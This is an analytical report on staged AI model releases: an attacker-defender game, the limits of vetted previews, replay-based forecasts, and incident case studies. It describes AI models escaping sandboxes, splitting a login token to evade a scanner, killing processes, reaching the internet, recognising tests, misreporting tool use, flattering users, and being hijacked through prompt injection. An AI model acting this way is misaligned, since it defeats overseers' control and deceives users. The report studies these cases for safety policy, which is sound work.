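The game has three players: an AI company, a defender and an attacker. The company moves first. It can release a new model to everyone at once, keep it from everyone, or give it to the defender some weeks before the attacker. The defender then races to patch one or more flaws in a piece of software before the attacker can exploit them. The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or can work backwards from a shipped patch. Each attack then does damage in proportion to the number of unpatched systems.

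Each player attempts one step a week, and the quality of their AI model sets the chance that it succeeds. If a step succeeds with probability *p* each week, it takes 1/*p* weeks on average, so the expected time to finish is the sum over all the steps:

$$\text{Expected weeks} = \sum_i \frac{1}{p_i}$$

Applying the paper's estimates to a single flaw shows why a head start helps. The totals below leave out the attacker's option of working backwards from a patch.

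| Weekly chance of success | Defender with Mythos Preview | Attacker with Mythos Preview | Attacker with Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | 31% | 31% | 22% |
| Write the patch or exploit | 31% | 26% | 14% |
| Test the patch | 37% | – | – |
| Ship the patch | 100% | – | – |
| Expected weeks in total | 10.2 | 7.1 | 11.7 |

If both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker is ready about three weeks before the defender ships a patch, but if the attacker has only the previous model, the defender ships first by about a week and a half. Giving both sides better AI does not solve the defender's problem, because the defender has more steps to complete. In the full game, moving both players from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 per week and leaves the defender hardly better off.

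The company's payoff is the defender's welfare minus a cost for every week of delay. With two flaws, the best head start for Mythos Preview is 24 weeks, which lowers the frequency of attacks to 0.27. With one flaw, it is 12 weeks. Landolt and colleagues varied their estimates of the models' abilities and found that some head start was best in 95% of cases. But they had no data on what delay costs a company, so they tried a range of values and chose one from the middle. A higher cost makes the best head start shorter.

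The actual gap between Glasswing's announcement and Fable 5's release was nine weeks, shorter than either figure. However, the game doesn't include safeguards, which Landolt and colleagues leave to future work. If Fable 5's classifiers worked, its release on 9 June gave attackers only Opus 4.8's cybersecurity abilities, and the partners with Mythos 5 kept their lead. In that case, the classifiers were now protecting that lead, as the delay had before, and a universal jailbreak would have ended it at once.

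The game also leaves out rival companies. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone 93 days after Glasswing began, so even with safeguards on both companies' models, Anthropic alone could not have guaranteed defenders a 168-day lead.

A more basic problem is that the game's defender never has to wait before taking the next step. In Glasswing, findings piled up while people checked them, reported them and waited for overworked maintainers. Defenders may therefore need a longer window than the game implies, or a longer window may achieve little unless someone pays for more maintainers. Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security organisations, far less than the $100 million it offered in free use of the model that finds the flaws.

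### Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon

Google took a similar first step on 30 September 2026, when it withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public "for now", according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Trusted cyber defenders got the model without its cybersecurity guardrails, while developers, businesses and consumers were to get it later, Zorz (2026) reported in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*. Google already had a suitable channel in the Fairwind Program, which gives governments and trusted partners limited access to Google's cyber defence tools. Flynn (2026) had announced the program four weeks earlier in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*.

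*Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Google said wider access would start with developers who pay to use its models and subscribers to its AI Ultra plan, but confirmed no date for a general launch. Google said who would get access next, whereas Anthropic had said in April, though vaguely, what had to improve first. Paying for a subscription is poor evidence that someone is trustworthy, so the order of access after the first group looks more commercial than protective. Google may have set safety conditions for each step, but it is unclear what they were.

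*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published on 13 October, sets out Google's approach to the model's safety and security. Fifteen days later, Google unveiled a successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, and again limited it to trusted defenders. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber Defense* (The Culled Criterion, 2026), an article by an AI-assisted news site, points out that Carbon's public test scores came from a version without guardrails. Those scores help a defender decide whether to apply for access, but they don't help anyone judge whether the version with guardrails would be safe to give to the public.

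The two announcements came four weeks apart. Glasswing's partners each took about that long to find their first few hundred flaws, and maintainers took much longer to repair them. A company that replaces its best model every month can still use a limited stage to give defenders early use of each one, and Anthropic turned Glasswing into a standing access tier in October. But such a company will have little time to learn from one model's stage before deciding about the next.

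## Who is admitted and which harms a limited release can show

Google and Anthropic first gave their strongest models to organisations they trusted, which rarely include the people safeguards are meant to stop, so a longer limited release would not necessarily have taught them much more about misuse. How much a limited release can show about a harm depends on whether its participants could cause that harm, how much they use the model, and how long the harm takes to appear.

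### What vetted partners can show

The expected amount of misuse is the product of three quantities:

$$\text{Misuse per user} = \text{share of users who try} \times \text{attempts each} \times \text{chance that an attempt succeeds}$$

Vetting leaves almost no one in the preview who would attempt misuse, so the preview will record almost none whether an attempt has a 1% or a 90% chance of success. Safeguards are supposed to lower that chance. Everyone on a red team attempts misuse, so its results are direct evidence about the chance of success, although they can't show how many members of the public would try. According to OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute often needed only hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute's testers could read the exact wording of the rules and the monitoring model's reasoning, so a criminal would probably need longer. Preview partners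 doing their normal work would not have produced any estimate of how long a jailbreak takes.

Vetted partners and red teams are not much use for testing some safeguards. OpenAI looks for suspicious patterns across an account's conversations, and may restrict or ban the account. To find out how well this works, it has to observe people who misuse the model over a long period while trying to look innocent. Vetted partners have no reason to behave this way, and a red team would have to imitate it.

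Partners are much better at revealing wrongly blocked requests, as they did in GPT-5.6's preview, because the developer can treat nearly every block as a mistake. Partners can also show how reliable the model is on long, real tasks and how often it causes accidents, which don't require a malicious user. For example, OpenAI's employees were doing ordinary work when Sol cleaned up the wrong virtual machines.

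Even for accidents, partners' experience may understate the risk to the public. A large security company probably has backups, separate test systems and staff who know what to check, while many members of the public have none of these.

### How selection distorts a trial

Medical trials have had the same problem. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) describes two large 1990s trials of surgery on the carotid artery in the neck. Only experienced hospitals and surgeons with low death rates could take part. The trials found the operation relatively effective, and its use nearly doubled. Wennberg and colleagues then found significantly higher death rates at hospitals outside the trials, where drugs might have been better for some patients.

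Allcott measured this kind of bias in an American energy-saving programme. The company Opower mailed households reports that compared their energy use with their neighbours' and suggested ways to save. By February 2013, 58 electric utilities had used the reports in 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million households. Allcott used detailed data on 508,000 households at the first ten sites to predict the savings at the next 101, adjusting for differences such as house size and electric heating.

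The reports reduced electricity use at the later sites by an average of 1.26%. The predictions were 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points higher, depending on the method, so they overstated the effect by a third to a half. In a national programme, an error of that size would exaggerate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

This result could arise without cheating because utilities in environmentalist areas were more likely to adopt the programme, and their customers responded more strongly. Many utilities also started with the households that used the most electricity and had the most to save. Each early trial gave a sound estimate for its own site, but the early sites weren't typical. Even after adjustment for known differences, predictions for individual later sites had no correlation with the actual results. A developer that adjusts its partners' results for company size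 or industry could fail in the same way.

Participants may also behave differently because they are in a trial. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) used 19,812 government documents to identify 633 policy experiments that central ministries and commissions began between 1980 and 2020. The government would try a policy in a few places, often in several waves, before deciding whether to extend it nationwide. It eventually extended about 54% of the policies.

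China's national planning commission said that test sites should be fairly representative, but in 80.7% of the experiments they were richer on average than the places left out. Ministries assigned some sites and let other local governments volunteer. Local leaders with better prospects of promotion took part in more experiments, and ministries assigned 28.8% more experiments to a province when someone who had worked there became minister. Wang and Yang estimate that such incentives explain nearly half of the bias toward richer sites. Prefectures with recent unrest were also less likely to become test sites. This is the closest parallel to vetting, because it tends to leave out the places where a policy might have gone most badly wrong.

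Local governments spent about 5% more on the policy area being tested during an experiment, but not when the policy became national. A developer might create a similar difference by giving preview partners engineers to call and quick fixes that ordinary customers would not get.

The central government didn't fully allow for any of this when it judged the results. If a county's land revenue doubled during an experiment because of an unrelated windfall, the policy's chance of national adoption rose by 2.9 percentage points. Policies' estimated effects on local economic growth were 74% smaller after the national roll-out than during the experiments. Wang and Yang can't neatly separate the effect of choosing richer places from that of the extra effort, and many other things influence growth. Even so, a gap that large suggests that the experiments led the government to seriously overestimate its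 policies' effects.

In both studies, the trial sites differed from the rest of the country only in degree. Evidence about misuse from a limited release is likely to be far more biased, because a vetted security company and a criminal want opposite things from the same model.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that a developer solves the selection problem and its participants are perfectly typical. It would still need a great deal of use to rule out a rare harm. If the harm occurs in a share *p* of sessions, and the sessions are independent, the chance of seeing no cases in *n* sessions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

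$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. To show that a harm occurs in fewer than 1 in 100,000 sessions, a developer needs about 300,000 sessions without a case. If the public used the model for 100 million sessions a day, a harm at that rate would still happen 1,000 times a day.

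A case might still occur in a smaller preview. There would need to be about 92,000 sessions for a 60% chance of at least one case, which is the detection rate used in the earlier value-of-information example. These figures also assume that the developer notices every case. If its monitoring catches four in five, the number of sessions needed rises from 300,000 to 375,000. OpenAI's system caught about four in five of the deliberately difficult cyber cases in its tests of GPT-5.6.

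A preview could plausibly reach these numbers, since 20 organisations each running 1,000 sessions a day would reach 300,000 in 15 days. But to estimate how many of its customers would misuse the model, the developer has to count customers instead of sessions. If it picked 20 customers at random and none misused the model, up to 14% of all its customers could still do so. (The shortcut gives 15% because it is less accurate for small numbers.) The roughly 20 companies in GPT-5.6's preview weren't a random sample, so their good behaviour doesn't establish even that weak limit for the public.

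More sessions don't help if the harm takes longer to develop than the stage lasts. Someone who will be unhealthily dependent on a chatbot after three months may look like any other user after two weeks. Other harms build up from individually minor events. If a model writes slightly less secure code, a reviewer could reasonably pass each piece, and the damage would become visible only once thousands of companies relied on that code.

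Some harms depend on how many people have access to the model. Glasswing's reports overwhelmed some volunteer maintainers, but a trial with only two partners might have caused no trouble. Someone who discovers a jailbreak in a small preview may be the only one who uses it, but after general availability that person can post it online, and thousands of people may try it the same day. The rate of misuse can then jump, and the rule of three applies only if the rate stays constant.

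### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Developers can get large samples of realistic use without releasing the model to anyone. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe a method that OpenAI uses for this. It has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
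2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit that searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour nobody has recorded before.
4. Have another AI model label each reply for known problems, such as hateful content or lying about the use of tools. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast for that problem.
5. After the release, label a sample of real conversations in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

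The researchers used conversations only from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models, and removed identifying details first. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's own account of the method, reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 across several releases. If the true rate of a problem is 10 in 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000.

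The forecasts for GPT-5.4, which covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour, show how much the errors vary. These are some of the results, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
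| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast that lies about tools would triple is impressive. The forecast for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, was badly wrong. OpenAI would have expected it to become much rarer, but it became three times as common, and the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. The forecast for emotional reliance also got the direction of change wrong. Errors like these could falsely reassure a developer shortly before a launch.

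Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with assuming that nothing would change. The simulation did better for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but was no more accurate on average by the measure they had chosen in advance. It came closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least half. Developers most need to foresee these large changes, but can't know beforehand which behaviours will be affected. The researchers registered their first forecasts before GPT-5.4's release, then improved the method and registered new forecasts after the release but before looking at the outcomes. The figures in the table are therefore a fair test of accuracy, but OpenAI did not have all of them when it decided to launch.

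The method can also find problems that nobody was looking for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that their audit would have detected it before that model's release. But this is only one example, and a fairly common behaviour, so it is weak evidence that the audit would detect rarer ones. When they audited about 700,000 real replies from GPT-5.4, they assumed that the audit would reliably detect a new behaviour only if it occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new behaviours. On those assumptions, they could rule out only behaviours more common than about 2.9 in 100,000. The rule of three would have given 0.4 in 100,000, so it overstates how much a real search can rule out.

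Several blind spots would remain even with a perfect simulation:

- The new model writes only one reply, so the method doesn't show how the user would respond to it or what might develop over weeks. In early experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.
- The ChatGPT samples left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' software.
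- A failure that happens once in ten million conversations probably won't appear in a sample of one million.
- The old conversations contain only what people asked the old model. Someone who found it useless for hacking may have stopped asking, and could try again with a more capable one.

For GPT-5.4, most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, while changes in what people asked mattered less. Williams and colleagues warn that this may not hold for a much more capable model, which is the kind developers are most likely to release in stages.

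To forecast how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave, OpenAI used it to replay past conversations with GPT-5.5. OpenAI checked the simulation by replaying GPT-5.5's conversations with the same model, and the results were off by a median factor of 1.2 for prohibited content and 1.5 for behaviour such as deceiving users. This tests how realistic the simulation is, but not whether people will ask a new model for different things. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the method too much. It forecast that prohibited sexual content would rise 40% with Sol, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. OpenAI judged that this still met its safety standard, but did not say what rate would have failed.

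### What live use adds

One argument for a live stage is that models sometimes recognise tests and may behave better in them. Apollo Research found that Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. In the UK institute's tests of whether Sol would sabotage safety research, Sol showed awareness of being tested 3.2% of the time in ordinary tasks and 9% of the time when the task began with sabotage already under way. The institute found little sabotage, but this awareness makes it less certain that Sol would behave as well in real use.

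Such figures include only the awareness testers can see, mostly in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The lower figure for Sol could mean it recognised fewer tests, or that it wrote about them less often. In one Apollo assessment of whether Sol would deliberately underperform, it was also completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of samples.

Replaying real conversations is an alternative to live use, and it seems to remove most of the clues that a model is being tested, at least in ordinary chat. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labeled at least 98.9% of the transcripts in each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones.

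This is harder for agents, which take many steps on their own and use tools such as file systems and websites. OpenAI doesn't want an unreleased model to delete real files during a test, so another model imitates the tools' responses. In an experiment with employees' coding sessions, a judge model had to pick the real session from pairs of real and simulated ones. At first it mistook the simulation for the real session only 11.6% of the time. Once the imitating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code, and past tool responses, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. For Sol the rate was 42%, so the judge did slightly better than chance.

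Live use can confirm a simulation's results. Replays of employees' coding sessions indicated an increase in seriously unwanted actions about as large as the one OpenAI saw when employees used Sol. This match is good evidence that the simulation was accurate, and OpenAI obtained it without outside partners.

A live stage is most useful for observing what a replay cannot contain: users who change their behaviour, new kinds of request, real consequences and real attackers. It could also catch bad forecasts before the full release, if its participants were typical enough. At the rates in the table, 100,000 ordinary replies from GPT-5.4 would have contained about 35 cases of calculator hacking where the forecast implied two, and about 32 of emotional reliance where it implied 11. Neither gap is plausibly due to chance. A brief release to a small random share of ChatGPT accounts could have supplied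 that many replies, whereas a release to twenty security-minded companies might never have produced the kind of conversation in which emotional reliance appears.

### Outside tests of Fable 5

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's safeguards made it difficult for outsiders to test Claude Fable 5, even though general availability should at least allow such testing. When the classifiers diverted a question to Opus 4.8, Anthropic's coding app recorded the switch in a separate log, so testers had to search the log to learn which model had answered. Software that connected to Fable 5 directly got a refusal to any flagged question, unless the tester chose to have Opus 4.8 retry it. Testers handled these switches and refusals in different ways.

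| Tester | Treatment of flagged questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Counted Opus 4.8's answers towards Fable 5's score | First place on its general index, with Opus 4.8 used on about 8% of tasks |
| Vals AI | Published scores with Opus 4.8's answers and with refusals counted as failures | 93.2% and 55.6% on graduate-level science questions |
| Agents' Last Exam | Separated the tasks that Fable 5 did alone | 22.8% passed on those tasks, 22.0% overall |
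| ARC Prize Foundation | Declined to run its verified tests | None |

The ARC Prize Foundation objected to a different policy. Anthropic kept all prompts and answers for 30 days, and the foundation did not want to hand over its secret test questions.

Vals AI's two science scores put the same product in second and 94th place. Both are correct. The higher score is closer to what a customer using Anthropic's apps would get, while the lower one shows how much of the test Fable 5 was allowed to answer itself. The safeguards also diverted about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, although Anthropic said they affected fewer than 5% of sessions. Both figures could be accurate, because difficult test questions aren't typical of everyday use. Vetted partners are similarly unrepresentative of the public.

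Outsiders judging the release would also want to know what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards. They could not learn this from Fable 5 while the safeguards worked. They might have learned it from Mythos 5, which lacked the cyber safeguards, but independent testers couldn't evaluate it. Keeping Mythos 5 from the public was reasonable, but a few outside testers could have had access under the same conditions as the partners.

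Anthropic can also adjust the classifiers at any time, so a score can go out of date even if the model stays the same. In June, Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. The biology result was probably obsolete by August, when Anthropic introduced the narrower biology classifier.

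## What developers did when a stage produced bad news

When a developer finds problems during a limited stage, it can stop the release, delay it, change it or go ahead anyway. If it goes ahead, it may have to reverse the release later. The best-documented cases include all of these outcomes, but only one release was stopped entirely, and the trial's findings may not have been the reason.

| Effect | Case | Bad news | Who noticed | What the developer did, and how fast |
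|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaffected | Bing chatbot tests in India, 2022 | The chatbot insulted a user | The user, on a public forum | Microsoft launched a Bing chatbot 11 weeks later |
| Altered | Bing preview, 2023 | Threats and insults in long chats | Users and journalists | Microsoft capped the length of chats after 10 days |
| Reversed | GPT-4o update, 2025 | Flattery | Testers before the launch, the public afterwards | OpenAI began to withdraw it after three days |
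| Delayed and altered | Claude for Chrome, 2025 | Attackers could hijack the model | Anthropic's red team | Anthropic kept it to a small group for three months |
| Delayed | OpenAI's long-running model, 2026 | It got round limits on its access | OpenAI, during staff use | OpenAI paused access, then restored it with new safeguards |
| Delayed (training only) | OpenAI research model, September 2026 | It reached the internet | An automatic monitor | OpenAI stopped the run within three hours and paused other work until 1 October |
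| Stopped, for unclear reasons | Voice Engine, 2024 | Risk of impersonation | OpenAI, before the preview | OpenAI never released it generally |

Fable 5's withdrawal in June 2026 was another reversal, while GPT-5.6's launch went ahead on time even though outside testers had defeated its safeguards.

### Bing

Microsoft began testing a chatbot codenamed Sydney with some users of its Bing search engine in India in late 2020. On 23 November 2022, one of these users complained on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot had become rude and had said that reporting it would be useless. On 7 February 2023, Microsoft released a new Bing chatbot to people on a waiting list. Within days, users were posting conversations in which it insulted or threatened them. It also told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

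On 17 February, Microsoft limited users to five turns per chat and 50 a day. It said that very long chats could confuse the model and that it had not fully expected people to use the chatbot for entertainment. It relaxed the limits slightly four days later and dropped the waiting list in May.

The forum complaint is uncertain evidence that Microsoft missed a warning. The company tested several models in India, and the complaint may have been about an older model than the one it launched. It is also not known whether anyone responsible for the launch read the complaint. The approval process was also weak. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Roose that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft denied this at first, then confirmed that some tests had used such a model before the board reviewed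 them. The board is therefore unlikely to have decided before those tests what result would stop the launch.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI had mixed evidence about an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small share of users who tested the new version seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who had talked to the model thought its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them at the expense of the truth.

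OpenAI sided with the users and completed the update on 25 April. People soon posted examples of the model praising absurd business plans and applauding a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication. On the night of 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The user test was badly suited to finding this problem, because many people enjoy flattery. OpenAI also thought that training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had helped cause the problem. Users' approval therefore influenced both the model's training and the later judgement of whether it was ready. The testers did express a vague doubt, but OpenAI had no rule for weighing such doubts against favourable numbers.

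OpenAI later called the launch the wrong decision. It promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when it couldn't measure them precisely, and to let volunteers try some updates early. The first promise matters more, because adding testers would achieve little if the company could still discount their doubts.

The episode gives some support to the argument that a company can launch a hosted model and watch it closely, since OpenAI withdrew the update within days. But this problem was easy to spot. If a model gave subtly worse medical advice, users would be much less likely to post examples the same weekend.

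### Claude for Chrome

Anthropic published its bad news at the start of a pilot. In August 2025, it offered Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Claude read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms, to 1,000 subscribers to Max, its most expensive individual plan. The main danger of the extension is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a page or an email and the model follows them as if they came from the user.

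Its red team had run 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. In one, an email disguised as a security notice contained instructions to delete the user's messages, and the model deleted them without asking.

| Test | Before new defences | After new defences |
|---|---|---|
| All 123 test cases | 23.6% of attacks succeeded | 11.2% |
| Four attack types specific to browsers | 35.7% | 0% |

The defences included asking the user before risky actions, blocking the extension on financial and some other sites, and using classifiers to spot suspicious instructions. Anthropic said it wanted to bring attack success rates much closer to zero before offering the extension more widely.

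In November, Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers. It reported that, with stronger safeguards, about 1% of attacks succeeded against its new model, Claude Opus 4.5, and called this a meaningful remaining risk. In December, it gave access to everyone on a paid plan.

This comes close to a progression criterion. Anthropic chose a measure of the main danger, published a bad result and expanded access after the result improved. But "much closer to zero" sets no numerical threshold, so Anthropic could have declared itself satisfied at 5%. The 11.2% and 1% results also aren't directly comparable, because the November test used an automated attacker that adapted its methods over repeated attempts. The later test was probably harder, which makes the improvement more impressive.

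The total number of successful attacks could have risen even though the risk to each user fell. If each user meets the same number of attacks, an elevenfold increase in users, to about 11,000, offsets the cut in the attack success rate from 11.2% to 1%. Anthropic almost certainly had more paying customers than that.

Both sets of figures came from Anthropic's own attacks. The 1,000 users may have shown the company how people browse and which kinds of attack they met, but the published results don't separate their contribution from the red team's. As with GPT-5.6, the best evidence emerged during the limited stage but may not have come from the participants.

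### Voice Engine

OpenAI's Voice Engine can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. OpenAI tested it privately from late 2023 with a few partners, including an education company and doctors helping a patient who had lost fluent speech. Developers rarely say publicly that they might not release a technology, but when OpenAI announced the preview on 29 March 2024, it said the tests and public discussion would inform whether, as well as how, to release Voice Engine at scale.

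A year later, TechCrunch reported that Voice Engine was still limited to a small set of partners. OpenAI had planned to offer it to as many as 100 trusted developers on 7 March 2024 but postponed that launch. It later began offering custom voices to approved business customers, who had to provide a recording of the speaker's consent.

Of the releases covered here, Voice Engine came closest to being stopped, but it is weak evidence that a preview can stop a release. OpenAI's main worry, impersonation in an election year, predated its announcement of the preview. A call faking President Biden's voice had already reached New Hampshire voters in January. The partners used the tool for worthwhile purposes with the speakers' consent, so OpenAI could learn little about fraud from their experience. OpenAI published no finding that led it to hold back. It may have judged the risk too high regardless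 of what the partners found, or it may have had more profitable products to work on.

### Trouble during staff use

A developer's staff usually work with a model before any partner sees it. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI gave some employees a model designed to work unaided for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes two kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed.

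In one case, OpenAI asked the model to improve the training of a small language model and post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The public benchmark's instructions said to post results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, then posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already copied the method. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login token to retrieve other systems' private solutions. The model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled them when it needed the token.

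OpenAI paused access. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to retain its instructions for longer, and built a monitor that checks a whole session instead of one action at a time. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access some weeks before publishing its account on 20 July.

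This is a strong case of a stage working as intended, because limited use exposed a serious problem, access stopped, and the model came back only after OpenAI had tested a repair. The test of the repair was less demanding, since OpenAI replayed failures it already knew about, which gave little evidence about new ones. In one action that OpenAI classed as low severity, the model tried to kill every process it had permission to kill on that machine, and failed only because the command timed out.

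OpenAI had strengthened the stage where it had seen trouble, but around the same time it had a much worse failure at another stage. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation in July, an AI agent escaped its restrictions and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did not plan to release, was mainly responsible, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had concentrated on staff use and its largest training runs, and had not covered every run that used tools.

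OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. The company said that the stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that monitoring took roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. Delays and computing use on this scale make it harder to dismiss the pause as a gesture.

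Other developers did not necessarily agree that they needed a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic said its guardrails already prevented the misbehaviour that might require one. OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing or staging some releases, but neither was stopping.

### The September pause

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model in training was using a stored copy of the web to answer a question. It found a gap in the system that translates website names into addresses and used that gap to send questions to an outside chatbot.

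TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. In August, OpenAI had announced that staff were expected to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. An alert about a model on the live internet should presumably have counted as top-priority, in which case the run lasted about two hours too long.

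OpenAI wrote in its incident report that its safety case had assumed the model "could not access the live internet" (quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. The incident showed that the assumption about internet access was false, so OpenAI could no longer rely on the argument's conclusion. It paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had checked that the gap was closed and had attacked the system again to look for others.

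When a developer writes down its argument in this way, bad news can show that a specific premise is false, which is much harder to weigh against good scores than a vague concern. GPT-4o's testers had only a feeling that something was off, and OpenAI could weigh that against good scores.

OpenAI dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. According to its incident report, it first stopped the affected run and later decided on the wider pause. OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing other incidents on 25 September, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). Publicity may therefore have influenced the wider pause, although the company would also have needed a few days to understand what had happened.

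OpenAI abandoned the training run of the model involved and planned to start a new one with more work on alignment, meaning how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend. For the other models, the pause ended after 11 days. The pause delayed training, but its effect on releases is unknown because OpenAI did not name any product whose release it delayed.

### Reviews between the stages

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how a model now moves from research to staff use to release. Before each move, OpenAI reviews the model and its safeguards. 日本時事新聞 reported that OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release if the evidence falls short of its standard.

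| Stage | What the model can reach | Checks before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated machines without live internet | Tests of alignment and of how easily OpenAI can monitor the model; replays of staff coding sessions |
| Staff use | The internet, Slack, OpenAI's source code and internal systems | Broader safety tests and automated attacks; a review of alerts from staff use; outside tests for the most capable models |
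| Release | A much wider range of users, tasks and systems | None, but OpenAI keeps looking for misuse |

OpenAI treats letting staff use a model as a large change in risk, because the model's actions can then directly affect the systems the company uses to build and run its products. It also added a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control acts on the servers that run the model, so it doesn't depend on each researcher writing a working stop function. It should prevent a repeat of September's failed shutdown, provided a person or the automatic system gives the order.

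The reviews provide a formal way for problems found during staff use to inform the release decision, which GPT-4o's testers lacked. A company that finds a problem before it has promised anyone the model can also change course without public embarrassment, which makes it closer to Campbell's experimental administrator.

However, OpenAI has not published the standard that the evidence must meet. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. But it described full safety cases as an aspiration, because new abilities make AI models harder to predict than aircraft or nuclear plants. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, with oversight from a board committee.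 Leaders who want to launch a model can therefore still overrule a bad review, and the public might never find out.

### What the record leaves out

These cases probably include too few stopped releases, because a developer that tests a feature on its staff and then drops it has no reason to tell anyone. This bias makes stages look less influential than they are.

Ignored warnings can go unreported just as easily. The Indian complaint about Bing's chatbot is known because the user happened to post it on a public forum. Suppose developers received 20 serious warnings, acted on ten and ignored ten. If they published six of the warnings they acted on and two of those they ignored, outsiders would conclude that developers act on 75% of warnings, when they acted on half. Nobody knows how large either bias is, so counting known cases can't show how often bad news changes a release.

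Companies also choose when to publish bad news and how to present it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got past the restrictions on an Australian government site for Medicare statistics, but the authorities heard about it only in September, according to TechSpot. When OpenAI described its long-running model in July, it presented the episode as support for iterative deployment. That reading is fair, but the episode also shows that OpenAI's tests had failed to predict what the model would do.

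OpenAI accounts for much of this record, perhaps because it has had more failures or discloses more of them. 日本時事新聞 reported that under OpenAI's disclosure policy, any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. This makes it harder for one manager to hide a bad result, although the company still makes the final decision.

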